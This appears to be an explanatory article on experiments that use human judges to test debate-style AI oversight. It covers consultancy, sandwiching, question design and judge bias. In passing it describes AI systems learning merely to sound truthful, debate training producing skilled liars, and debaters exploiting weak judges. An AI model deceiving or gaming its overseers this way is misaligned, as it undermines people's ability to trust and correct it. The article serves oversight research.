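# Group deliberation experiments as a test of debate-style AI oversight

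## What these experiments are meant to find out

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not judge unaided. One of the best-known proposals is debate, in which two debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Its success depends partly on the AI debaters and partly on the human judges, and researchers can study the humans without an advanced AI system. They give volunteers a hard question and let them hear arguments, divide the work, vote or talk it over. They then compare the volunteers' verdict with an answer they already have.

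### Why human feedback weakens

Developers often train AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

Human raters can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which is hard to perform but easy to recognise. But an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the rater to notice. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One could judge an economic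 policy by waiting several years to see whether the economy grew, but training an AI system that way would be very slow.

When raters can't judge whether an answer is correct, they still give ratings, and training then rewards whatever looks right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a model trained this way may learn merely to sound truthful. The problem also gets worse as training goes on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimising for approval removes the errors reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those they are least likely to catch. If so, a high approval rate is weakest as evidence where people most want to rely on it.

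### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed to have a second AI system look for the flaws. In its simplest form the protocol has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater learns to maximise its own chance of winning.

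OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the method, gives an example in which someone asks two AI agents, Alice and Bob, for the best place to go on vacation. Alice answers "Alaska", and it's hard to tell whether that is the best choice. Bob answers "Bali", which sounds better because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob counters that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

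The debate does not end when the judge feels certain, because the judge may be overlooking something. In the example, the judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's opening, having forgotten about the passport, and equally sure of Alaska after Alice's reply, not knowing about the expedited service.

The debaters in this exchange cover only some of what matters about Alaska and Bali, and they never mention the beaches. The debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the idea is that a path chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the branches they didn't take. This is also why a debater may not switch answers partway through. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at the board game Go, who couldn't evaluate a single move by a master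 but can count the score at the end.

They also give a mathematical version, with the human judge replaced by a fast algorithm *H* that checks whether a statement is true. Alone, *H* answers only questions it can settle directly. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence *x*, the system can answer questions of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) holds". If an opponent may reply with *y*, the form becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) holds". More rounds continue this alternation between "there is" and "for every". A debate whose length grows polynomially with the size of the question can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

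Counting primes shows how debate can make a claim easier for a judge to check. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob points again, and after about *n* halvings they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and test that number for primality, whereas checking the total directly would mean going through an exponentially long list. The debate proposal presents this as an analogy, because human judges, unlike an idealized algorithm, make mistakes.

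After training, the system can state its answer without a debate, so the judge's verdicts matter mostly because they train the system. Accepting one bad argument about a holiday in Bali does little harm, but thousands of such verdicts would teach the system to make bad arguments.

### The assumption that carries the method

Debate-style oversight depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a system trained to win debates will tend to become more honest, because lying loses, but if it is false, the same training will produce skilled liars. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

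The first test in "AI safety via debate" involved no people. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. Without that rule, the figure fell to 74.4%. The result is encouraging, but pixels differ from ordinary arguments. A debater could choose them misleadingly but could not make one up, and the classifier had no opinions that a liar might flatter.

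People do have such opinions, and the 2018 paper raised particular concern about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives this concern some support. It analyzes the written reasons that human judges gave for their verdicts. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, but no type of reasoning protected them from the biases that the arguments targeted. AI judges have weaknesses too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models by debate in front of a weaker AI judge. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless someone restricts them. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this in their tests, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

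The assumption may hold for some judges, questions and rules and fail for others, so experiments have to test when it holds rather than whether it is true in general.

### Amplification and consultancy

Amplification, a close relative of debate, answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for several people or AI assistants to handle. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, a human expert breaks a question into useful subquestions, has copies of the current AI system answer them, and combines the replies into a full answer. The system then learns to produce such answers on its own, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. The main difference from debate is that the subquestions go to independent copies of the system with no side to defend, rather than to someone defending an answer to the whole question. Christiano and colleagues tried the idea on five toy computing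 tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and noted that the trials therefore did not test whether people can split up real problems.

In consultancy, the usual comparison for debate, one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides. Nobody hopes to use it as an oversight method. Michael and colleagues, who introduced it, assigned the correct answer half the time and showed the judge both options. They also gave the consultant twice the usual space, so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate. They found that judges were more accurate with debate, which is some evidence of what the opponent contributes.

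Consultancy is meant as a worst case of RLHF, with an unreliable expert and nobody to contradict it. A real model trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time, so a judge's score under consultancy is not an estimate of how well present-day feedback works.

### Putting people in the machines' place

In 2019 no AI system could hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed using people in place of the two AI debaters, with a human judge as in the eventual set-up. This makes the test a social science experiment, open to people who know nothing about machine learning. It also lets researchers use questions about law, physics or ethics, where human biases show, instead of the toy problems that machines of the time could manage.

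Each experiment was meant to test whether, for a given task and judge, the winning strategy is honest. This is hard to establish because the debaters may not be using the winning strategy. Most people are out of practice at elaborate lying, so if the experimenter picks debaters at random, the honest side may win only because the liars are bad at it. An AI trained to win would not have that handicap. Experimenters can let debaters practise and keep those who win most, but they can never be certain that no better liar exists. A loss for the honest side is more convincing evidence, because if amateur liars can fool the judge, better ones presumably can too.

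Irving and Askell asked for help from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics, political science and social psychology, as well as the neighbouring fields of neuroscience and law. They wanted people who knew how humans reason and could design careful experiments. Their own informal attempts at OpenAI show why. In one game, the debaters argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, since few people can invent details that fast. An AI might be able to, so an honest win obtained this way would not show that honesty wins when AIs debate. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the layperson judging sat through the whole debate and sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did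 not realise it.

Irving and Askell also asked social scientists to find out how good ordinary people are as judges, whether good judges can be identified without already knowing the correct answers, whether their skill carries over to other subjects, and whether training or working in teams helps. Their model was the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. Irving and Askell hoped for "superjudges" who would be similarly skilled at judging.

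The original reason for using human debaters has since weakened. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 write the debates that human participants judged. But as Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not," so the need to study judges is as strong as before.

### Truth-tracking

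The standard for a good result in these experiments is truth-tracking, the degree to which a procedure's verdict depends on which answer is true. In practice, Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer and the judge doesn't, and counting a success when the truthful argument wins.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. Let *p* be the chance that the procedure picks A when A is true, and *q* the chance that it picks A when B is true. The difference *p* − *q* measures how much the verdict depends on the truth. If A and B are true equally often, accuracy equals ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2, so a procedure whose verdict doesn't depend on the truth is right 50% of the time, even if it looks thoughtful.

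Neither persuasion nor agreement shows that judges are accurate. If a judge in a consultancy always believes the consultant, and the experimenter assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time, the judge is persuaded every time but right only half the time. A panel can also agree unanimously on every question and be wrong on half of them. Carro and colleagues saw a version of this problem in panels made up of copies of one AI model, where judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

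The experiments are also meant to find out how deliberation affects participants' confidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that, in experiments on COVID-19 claims, consultancy tended to make judges more confident whether or not they were right. Carro and colleagues likewise report more confidence after consultancy and no gain in accuracy. An experimenter who only asked participants whether the session had helped them decide would probably have concluded that consultancy worked.

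High accuracy can be misleading about whether debate helped if the judges already knew the answer. Experiments therefore need to record what each judge believed before the debate, or include a separate group that answers without one.

### Three places where judgements combine

A debate-style procedure turns many judgements into one verdict. This can happen in a single judge's mind, when the parts of a divided task are put back together, or through a panel's vote or discussion. These processes go wrong in different ways, and an experiment on one provides little evidence about the others, although people sometimes speak of "aggregation" as if it were a single problem.

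A single judge has to weigh the debaters' arguments against each other. Irving and colleagues thought this could be difficult because a debate follows one line of argument, while many conclusions rest on several weak clues taken together. They suggested that one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary. This works when the clues simply add up, but they were not sure that it works otherwise. Clues that share a source do not simply add up, since three reports copied from one witness are worth about as much as one report. Bowkis and colleagues maintain that debate still has no good way of handling such correlated evidence. To study this, the experimenter needs judges who work alone, a record of their beliefs before and after the debate, and questions that no single fact can settle. Having each person judge only one debate, as Carro and colleagues did, also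 helps, because it keeps one debate from influencing how a judge sees the next.

In a divided task, the final answer can be wrong because someone asked useless subquestions, because a helper got one of them wrong, or because the person at the top combined good sub-answers badly. To find out which happened, the experimenter has to keep every intermediate question and answer. The experimenter also has to limit what each helper sees, or one clever helper will solve the whole problem and the experiment won't test whether dividing the task works. Ought, a research organisation, had already begun such work with teams of people by the time Irving and Askell wrote.

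A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same question. Majority voting was the first remedy that Irving and colleagues suggested for belief bias. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that voting can make a panel much more accurate than its members if each is right slightly more than half the time, but less accurate if each is right slightly less than half the time. The theorem assumes that the judges err independently, which they may not do if they share a misconception or have all read the same misleading transcript. A panel experiment therefore needs several judges on each question, so that researchers can see whether the judges make the same mistakes.

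Such an experiment also needs a verdict from every judge at each stage. Otherwise a vote might correct errors that the debate had caused, and the debate would wrongly get credit for the final score. Carro and colleagues asked panel members for verdicts before and after the debate, and took a further verdict after the group stage. They could calculate the effect of voting afterwards by combining the verdicts people had given separately. But discussion changes what people think, so to measure its effect they had to bring people together to talk, and then treat verdicts from the same room as statistically dependent.

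## Choosing questions with known answers

People would most want to use debate on questions that nobody can answer with confidence, but an experimenter can't score the judge's verdicts on those. Irving and Askell therefore advised starting with questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge can't, which puts the judge in roughly the position of a future overseer.

Using questions with known answers is only a partial solution. A good score means that the procedure helped people reach answers that other people already had. Applying that result to questions nobody has answered is an extrapolation, whichever test questions researchers choose.

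### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this kind of design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the AI model's ability at some task lies between that of the people supervising it and that of a group of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea in detail, using medical advice as an example. A language model has learned from more medical research than any one doctor has, but also from many outdated findings and bad advice on social media. People with no medical training try to get only good advice from it. They may question the model however they like, but they may not ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. When they are satisfied, doctors grade the result, and if it falls short, the researchers change the method and try again. The aim is a method that works the first time, before any expert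 has graded anything, because nobody could grade a system that surpassed every expert.

Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the answer keys of two existing question sets replaced the experts. The first set, MMLU, comes largely from practice exams. The second, QuALITY, is a reading test, and participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. On MMLU, participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone reached at most 66%. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Expert scores are much higher, at 93.5% on QuALITY and 90% on MMLU, although the MMLU figure is only a guess at what a committee of experts would achieve.

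Sandwiching also requires the non-experts to know when they have succeeded. With the model's help, participants' average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%, which was somewhat above their accuracy. They sometimes accepted plausible but false claims from the model. Bowman and colleagues also revealed the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do for a real overseer, though scores hardly improved from the first half of the work to the second.

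Michael and colleagues adapted the design by putting human debaters in the model's place. In either version, the experimenter has to create a knowledge gap, meaning that the debaters have some knowledge or ability that the judge lacks. The three main ways to create this gap imitate different advantages that an AI system might have over its overseer.

### Hiding a text from the judge

The simplest way is to let the debaters read a text that the judge may not read. Many debate experiments do this with *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts of up to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. *L-Eval* (2023), a test of AI models that reuses some of the questions, includes "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?" The options are that he needed a way back to Earth, expected a reward, respected Tate, or had no plan for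 his life. According to the answer key, he expected a reward. Someone who hasn't read the story would mostly have to guess.

Pang and colleagues tested each question on two groups of readers. Five people had only 45 seconds to skim the text and choose an answer. Another three or five read the whole text at their own pace, answered the question, and reported whether it had a single best answer and which wrong option was the most tempting. The majority answer became the key. The researchers dropped questions that had no clear majority or that most readers found ambiguous, and kept 88%. Half of the remaining questions count as hard, because most of the hurried readers got them wrong.

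For their debates, Michael and colleagues chose hard questions about fiction that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Each question also had to need more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would be less likely to settle it. The judge saw the correct answer and the wrong option that readers had most often called the best distractor. This pairing worked well, since in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters could then show short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. A round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Each extra round carried a small penalty for the judge, because with unlimited rounds the debaters could have revealed the whole story, and the judge would have known as much about it as they did.

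This resembles overseeing an AI system that has read thousands of documents its overseer has no time to read. But the judges lack only access to the text, and most of them could probably answer the question themselves after half an hour with the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, consider this limit artificial and expect superhuman systems to also have advantages in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. The guaranteed quotations also give judges firm evidence that a real overseer may not have.

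Researchers disagree somewhat about how much reasoning the stories require. *L-Eval* reports that extracting the right paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. If so, a debate could turn into a contest to find the best quotation. Pang and colleagues tested something similar by using the correct answer to search for relevant sentences, but their best model still scored only 78%, about 15 points below human readers. Models were much weaker in 2021, though, so the shortfall may be due more to the model than to the questions.

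### Picking a topic the judge doesn't know

The experimenter can instead ask about something unfamiliar to the judge, without changing what the judge can access. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life and exascale computing, and ten narrower subjects within each, making 100 items. Every item has a general pair of statements and a specific pair, and the debaters argue over the specific pair. In the supersonic aircraft item, the general pair is about whether humans have ever built aircraft that can reliably fly at or above the speed of sound. The specific pair is about American policy in the 1970s. According to the key, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false alternative is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable.

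The researchers took a true statement from a reliable source, then wrote a false one of similar length and detail that fitted the false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed should lean towards the false research story. This lets the experimenter sort judges by the beliefs they held about the general topic before reading anything.

Carro and colleagues describe a conflict between choosing questions with clear answers and choosing questions on which people hold strong prior beliefs. People have their strongest prior beliefs about matters such as politics, where there is often no agreed answer to score against. The study therefore used questions with clear answers, on which people held weaker beliefs. Before the debate, human judges chose the right specific statement about 48% of the time, which is close to guessing.

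Judges can start near 50% for different reasons, however. In the QuALITY debates, each judge was undecided. In the Carro experiments, about half the judges held the true general belief and half the false one, so many probably already leaned one way. Researchers can therefore see whether debate leads judges to abandon correct beliefs as well as adopt them, but the experiments are a poor test of how debate affects someone with no opinion.

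Questions on unfamiliar topics resemble the case of an AI system that knows a specialised field better than its overseer. They don't test difficult reasoning, because each answer depends on facts that a judge could look up in a few minutes, and experimenters have to prevent this. The debaters are also less certain to know more than the judge. The same AI model argued both sides, and the researchers inferred its knowledge advantage from general benchmarks without reporting how often it could pick the true statement itself.

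### Showing everyone the same evidence

The judge can also see everything the debaters see, as long as it's hard to work out what the evidence implies. Detective stories suit this well because the author names the culprit. Suppose someone empties a safe during a dinner party. The narrator mentions that the power failed at 8:15, and forty pages later the nephew says he was listening to a concert on a plug-in radio until 8:40. The judge reads the whole story except the last chapter and has to choose between the nephew and the butler. The nephew must be lying, but the judge has to connect two distant sentences to notice.

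Human debaters are no better at answering the questions than human judges, so the experimenter has to give them more information, such as the story's last chapter, or several more hours to read. With AI systems, the experimenter can instead create a gap in ability by pairing strong debaters with a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues did this in mathematics, logic and science, and also ran tasks in which only the debaters could read the source text. Debate helped the judge on these hidden-text tasks compared with answering alone, but the results were mixed when the debaters and judge had the same information. The judges were AI models, so people may respond differently, but the results are a reason not to assume that debate will work with one kind of gap because it worked with another. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very difficult questions, both with an explanatory article that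 only the debaters could read and with no article. This is a good way to compare the two gaps without changing the subject matter.

When all the evidence is shared, the judge is like an overseer who has the complete record of what an AI system did but can't tell what the steps accomplish together. This setup doesn't test cases where the overseer lacks knowledge, and a debater can't win by withholding evidence. Detective stories also have weaknesses. The radio proves that the nephew lied but not that he stole anything, so a dishonest debater could argue that he was hiding a love affair. His guilt is certain only because the author says so. Judges may also remember a famous story, or suspect the least likely character because they have read a lot of crime fiction.

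### Demonstrable answers

Even when the experimenter knows the answer, a debater may be unable to prove it to the judge. The social psychologist Patrick Laughlin, who studied groups, drew a related distinction between two ends of a continuum. Intellective tasks have a correct answer that someone can demonstrate, as in mathematics or logic. Judgemental tasks call for evaluations, such as moral or aesthetic ones, that have no demonstrably correct answer.

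A well-known puzzle shows what a demonstrable answer looks like. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack is looking at her. Many people reply that there is no way to tell, because Anne's status is unknown, but most accept the correct answer once they hear this argument.

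Laughlin and Alan Ellis gave four conditions for demonstrability. The group must share a way of reasoning about the problem and have enough information to solve it. Members without the answer must know enough to recognise it when someone proposes it, and whoever has it needs the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Debate experiments make these conditions harder to meet. A wider knowledge gap between the debaters and the judge makes it harder for the judge to recognise a correct answer, and the debater arguing against it tries to stop the judge from recognising it.

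The Anne puzzle easily meets all four conditions. A QuALITY question meets them in part, since a debater can quote real sentences from the story, but the judge still has to trust that the rest of the story doesn't change their meaning. The supersonic item has a factual answer, but a debater with a hundred words per turn and no verified sources can only assert it. Experimenters should record how demonstrable each answer is when choosing questions, because success on logic puzzles may mean only that the judges could follow a proof.

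A proof can't settle a question about values. Two people can agree on the survival chances of two patients and still disagree about who should get the last intensive-care bed. An experimenter could use the majority view of ethicists as the answer key, but would then count a judge with different values as mistaken. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because they could not have told whether a change of mind was an improvement. Many policy questions mix facts with values, and an experiment can score only the factual part.

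### Faults in the questions

If the answer key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions, and its errors are unrelated to the judges' choices, the measured difference *p* − *q* is 1 − 2*e* times the true difference. With a key that is wrong 5% of the time, a procedure that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 86% of the time. If the key repeats a popular misconception, measured accuracy can instead be too high, because judges who share the misconception get credit for it.

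Judges who already know the answers stand out because they score well without help. Bowman and colleagues found one such participant on each of their two tasks, with unaided scores of 84% and 89%, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. They removed both and acknowledged that this made it harder to notice cases where the model's help was useless. Screening people on separate questions beforehand would avoid the problem. Invented stories also help, but only with human judges, because a published story may have been in an AI judge's training data. AI judges without any assigned belief got about 80% of the Carro items right before the debate, which left them much less to learn from it than the human judges had.

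When the ground truth is open to dispute, people with full access to the evidence disagree with the answer key or with one another. In QuALITY, the question writer's own answer differed from the final key about 4% of the time, and *L-Eval* had to correct or delete some of the questions it reused. The Carro set includes a general statement that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Surgeons have implanted printed ear tissue, but nobody has transplanted a printed heart or kidney, so a well-informed judge might reject the statement and be counted among those with false beliefs.

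One sign of implausible false options is that people can pick the right answer from the wording alone. Pang and colleagues trained a model on the questions and options without the stories, and it scored 43%, where guessing would score 25%. In the debates by Michael and colleagues, human judges started with near-even beliefs, which suggests that they didn't notice the same clues or that choosing the best distractor removed most of them. Kenton and colleagues generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong option, which is easier to do for many question sets but lets in weak alternatives. Sweeping language can also give a false option away. One in the Carro set is that a fusion reactor was "unable to generate any plasma", and people who take many tests learn to distrust that kind of wording.

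Errors in items that no expert has checked are the hardest to detect from the results, because the judges were chosen for not knowing the subject. Carro and colleagues wrote their own statements and report that no domain experts verified them. They collected 507 human decisions, about five per item, which is too few to reveal an error in any single item. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the items before the experiment starts.

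### Checking one question

The supersonic item has an obscure subject and two believable statements, but it breaks the rule that the statements should be about equally long. The true statement has 16 words and the false one 27, and a judge with nothing else to go on may prefer the false one because it is more detailed.

The history causes more trouble, because a judge who knew it could reasonably choose the answer that the key marks as wrong. In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight only over land, and Concorde later crossed the Atlantic at supersonic speed to reach Washington and New York. There was also little market to constrain in 1973, since Concorde didn't begin passenger service until 1976. The supposedly false statement is close to what happened. The government paid for the development of an American supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971, partly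 because of doubts that it made economic sense, and NASA continued to study such aircraft through the rest of the decade.

A better pair of answers would be that in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, and that it banned supersonic airliners from landing at its airports. Both are plausible and about the same length, and the record of Concorde's flights rules out the second. This pair no longer separates people who think supersonic aircraft never existed from people who know they did, so it would suit an experiment with undecided judges better than one about prior beliefs. The experimenter should still test the question first by asking a few people from the same pool as the judges to answer it without a debate. If nearly all of them get it right, the question is too easy to show whether debate helps.

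## Choosing judges and allowing for their biases

Judges can give wrong verdicts even on well-made questions. Experimenters can average out errors from tiredness and misreading by collecting more judgements, but they need another way to handle beliefs that push many of a judge's verdicts in the same direction.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose an essay deserves 60 marks out of 100. Readers' marks vary by about 15 in either direction, and every reader also adds 10 marks because the essay is long. The variation is random error, since it lowers marks as often as it raises them. The 10 extra marks are systematic error, because they shift every mark in the same direction.

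Let *b* be the systematic error and σ the typical size of the random error (its standard deviation). If an examiner averages *n* independent marks, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + σ²/*n*. One reader is typically off by about 18 marks, the average of 25 readers by about 10.4, and the average of a thousand by about 10. The random part shrinks because high marks cancel low ones, but the extra 10 marks remain because no reader in this example undervalues long essays.

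Whether an error counts as random depends on what the examiner averages over. If one reader marks an essay on ten different days, averaging the marks removes the effect of the reader's moods but not of a personal dislike of semicolons. Ten different readers will probably disagree about semicolons, so averaging their marks largely cancels that error too. Averaging doesn't remove biases that the readers share, so a vote corrects less error when the judges have more biases in common.

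Systematic error also does more damage than random error when the verdicts train an AI system, because a model can't learn to exploit one-off, random mistakes. If judges consistently favor long answers, for example, the model can learn to write long answers. With a large amount of training data, the model would learn the judges' shared weaknesses especially well, because the random mistakes would average out.

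An accuracy score can hide a judge's bias toward accepting or rejecting claims. Imagine a credulous judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and an even-handed judge who accepts 65% of true claims and 35% of false ones. If half the claims are true, both judges are right 65% of the time. If four in five are true, the credulous judge scores 80% and the even-handed judge still scores 65%, even though each accepts true claims at a rate 30 points higher than false ones. Experimenters can prevent this difference in scores by using equal numbers of true and false claims.

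### Research on the supervisor

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studies systematic human error as a topic in its own right. Its *Cognitive Science* starts from the usual scalable oversight problem and assumes that a model's outputs have a real quality that someone could in principle establish. The raters have prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. UK AISI treats this as a mechanism design problem, which means looking for rules under which flawed judges still produce a good training signal.

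Some of its open questions are about how to make better use of the judgements people already give. Developers could give less weight to verdicts that a judge is unsure of, or to judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. They could also pool several raters' verdicts, or let raters talk to each other before they answer. Confidence weighting seems likely to help most with random error. If a popular misconception makes people confidently wrong, weighting by confidence gives it more influence.

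Giving judges more time may improve each judgement but leaves fewer judgements to train on. UK AISI notes that the best policy is to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices, but it isn't clear whether people do this when they judge AI outputs. Researchers also don't know whether judges who can question the model choose the most informative questions, or whether judges with weaker AI assistants tend to ignore them or follow them uncritically. The Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £15 million for alignment and control research, has invited applications to work on this agenda.

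*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for studying supervisors. People are handing consequential tasks to AI agents that act quickly, at large scale and in ways that are hard to inspect. These agents can solve expert-level problems and still fail in ways nobody would expect of a person, and they are not subject to the norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to people. Developers rely on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data and collecting preferences to auditing systems and monitoring their work. Yet, according to the paper, researchers have barely examined the cognitive and social properties of those judgements.

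Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks:

- judgements that are biased or change with the context
- values that differ between people and remain in dispute
- too little attention and time for the amount of work to be checked
- difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise
- too little expertise to verify an answer

Debate experiments with known answers are suited to studying judges' bias and lack of expertise. They are a poor test of how judges handle contested values, which have no answer key. They also put little strain on judges' attention, because a debate judge usually knows that one of the two sides is wrong. UK AISI points out that someone auditing an AI system may see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure.

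One can accept all this and still doubt Voudouris and colleagues' claim that alignment is "largely" a human problem. Even a faultless judge sees only some of a model's behaviour, and the model may learn something from the verdicts that the judge didn't intend. But faulty verdicts make that difficulty worse, and experiments on people can at least measure the faults.

### Counting corrected and corrupted verdicts

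If each judge gives a verdict before and after the debate, the experimenter can count how many verdicts were corrected (changed from wrong to right) and how many were corrupted (changed from right to wrong). The change in accuracy is the number corrected minus the number corrupted, divided by the number of judges.

Suppose 50 of 100 judges are right before a debate and 70 are right afterwards. The debate may have corrected 20 judges and misled none, or it may have corrected 45 and misled 25, half of those who were right at the start. A developer should worry much more about the second case, because a more skilful liar might mislead more judges.

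The experimenter should then turn the counts into rates. Suppose 60 of 100 judges start out right, all 100 believe whatever a consultant tells them, and the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. The consultant corrects 20 of the 40 wrong verdicts and reverses 30 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy falls to 50%. Both rates are 50%, so judges were as likely to change their minds when they were right as when they were wrong. A procedure tracks the truth only if judges who are wrong change their minds at a higher rate than judges who are right.

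Some judges change their verdict simply because they are asked twice. Unsure judges do this most, and it is another form of random error. To measure it, the experimenter can ask one group for two verdicts with no debate in between. Any correction or corruption beyond that group's rate is more plausibly due to the arguments. Asking for a verdict before the debate can also affect the result, since people sometimes defend a view because they have already stated it. To check for this, the experimenter can ask some judges for only a final verdict.

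It's worth asking judges how confident they are both before and after the debate, because verdicts alone miss changes in confidence. If a judge goes from 55% to 95% sure of a false claim, the debate has clearly misled them, but their verdict hasn't changed, so they count as neither corrected nor corrupted.

### Judges with opposed beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is the fullest test so far of how debate works on people with strong prior beliefs. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people through Prolific, an online service for recruiting study participants, and kept 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

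Each judge marked a claim as true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The claims included that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks and that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. The researchers matched claims to the questions each judge had answered in the survey. The judge then went through three rounds with either one AI consultant or two AI debaters, wrote a comment in each, and judged the claim again. The AI advisers could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and their instructions put winning ahead of complete honesty. Judges had no access to the sources, so they had to rely on the arguments.

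After debate, the judges were right 70.1% of the time. Debate improved accuracy over consultancy by 15.2 percentage points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptical ones. Much of the difference between these gains came from consultancy, where mainstream judges did worse than sceptics. After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The difference between the groups may be due to chance, however. Rahman and colleagues compared them using odds ratios, here the odds that a mainstream judge was right divided by the odds that a sceptical judge was right. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.70 in consultancy, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.10, and 1.10 in debate, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.71. The debate ratio was an estimated 1.55 times the consultancy ratio, with an interval from 0.87 to 2.74. All three intervals include 1, so it is a reasonable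 hypothesis, but not yet an established result, that debate helps mainstream judges more. Perhaps people who distrust official accounts also distrust a lone AI adviser, which would protect them from bad consultants, but nobody tested that explanation.

Debate also improved calibration, which is how closely judges' confidence matches how often they are right. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges would have scored slightly better by always saying 50% before hearing any argument, and much better by doing so after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that debate reduced harmful reversals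 of belief, the corrupted verdicts described above.

The arguments were fairly sober. Two AI models rated the transcripts and detected the use of conflicting evidence as a strategy in about two thirds of the debates and roughly half of the consultancies. They rarely found attempts to build rapport or tell moving stories.

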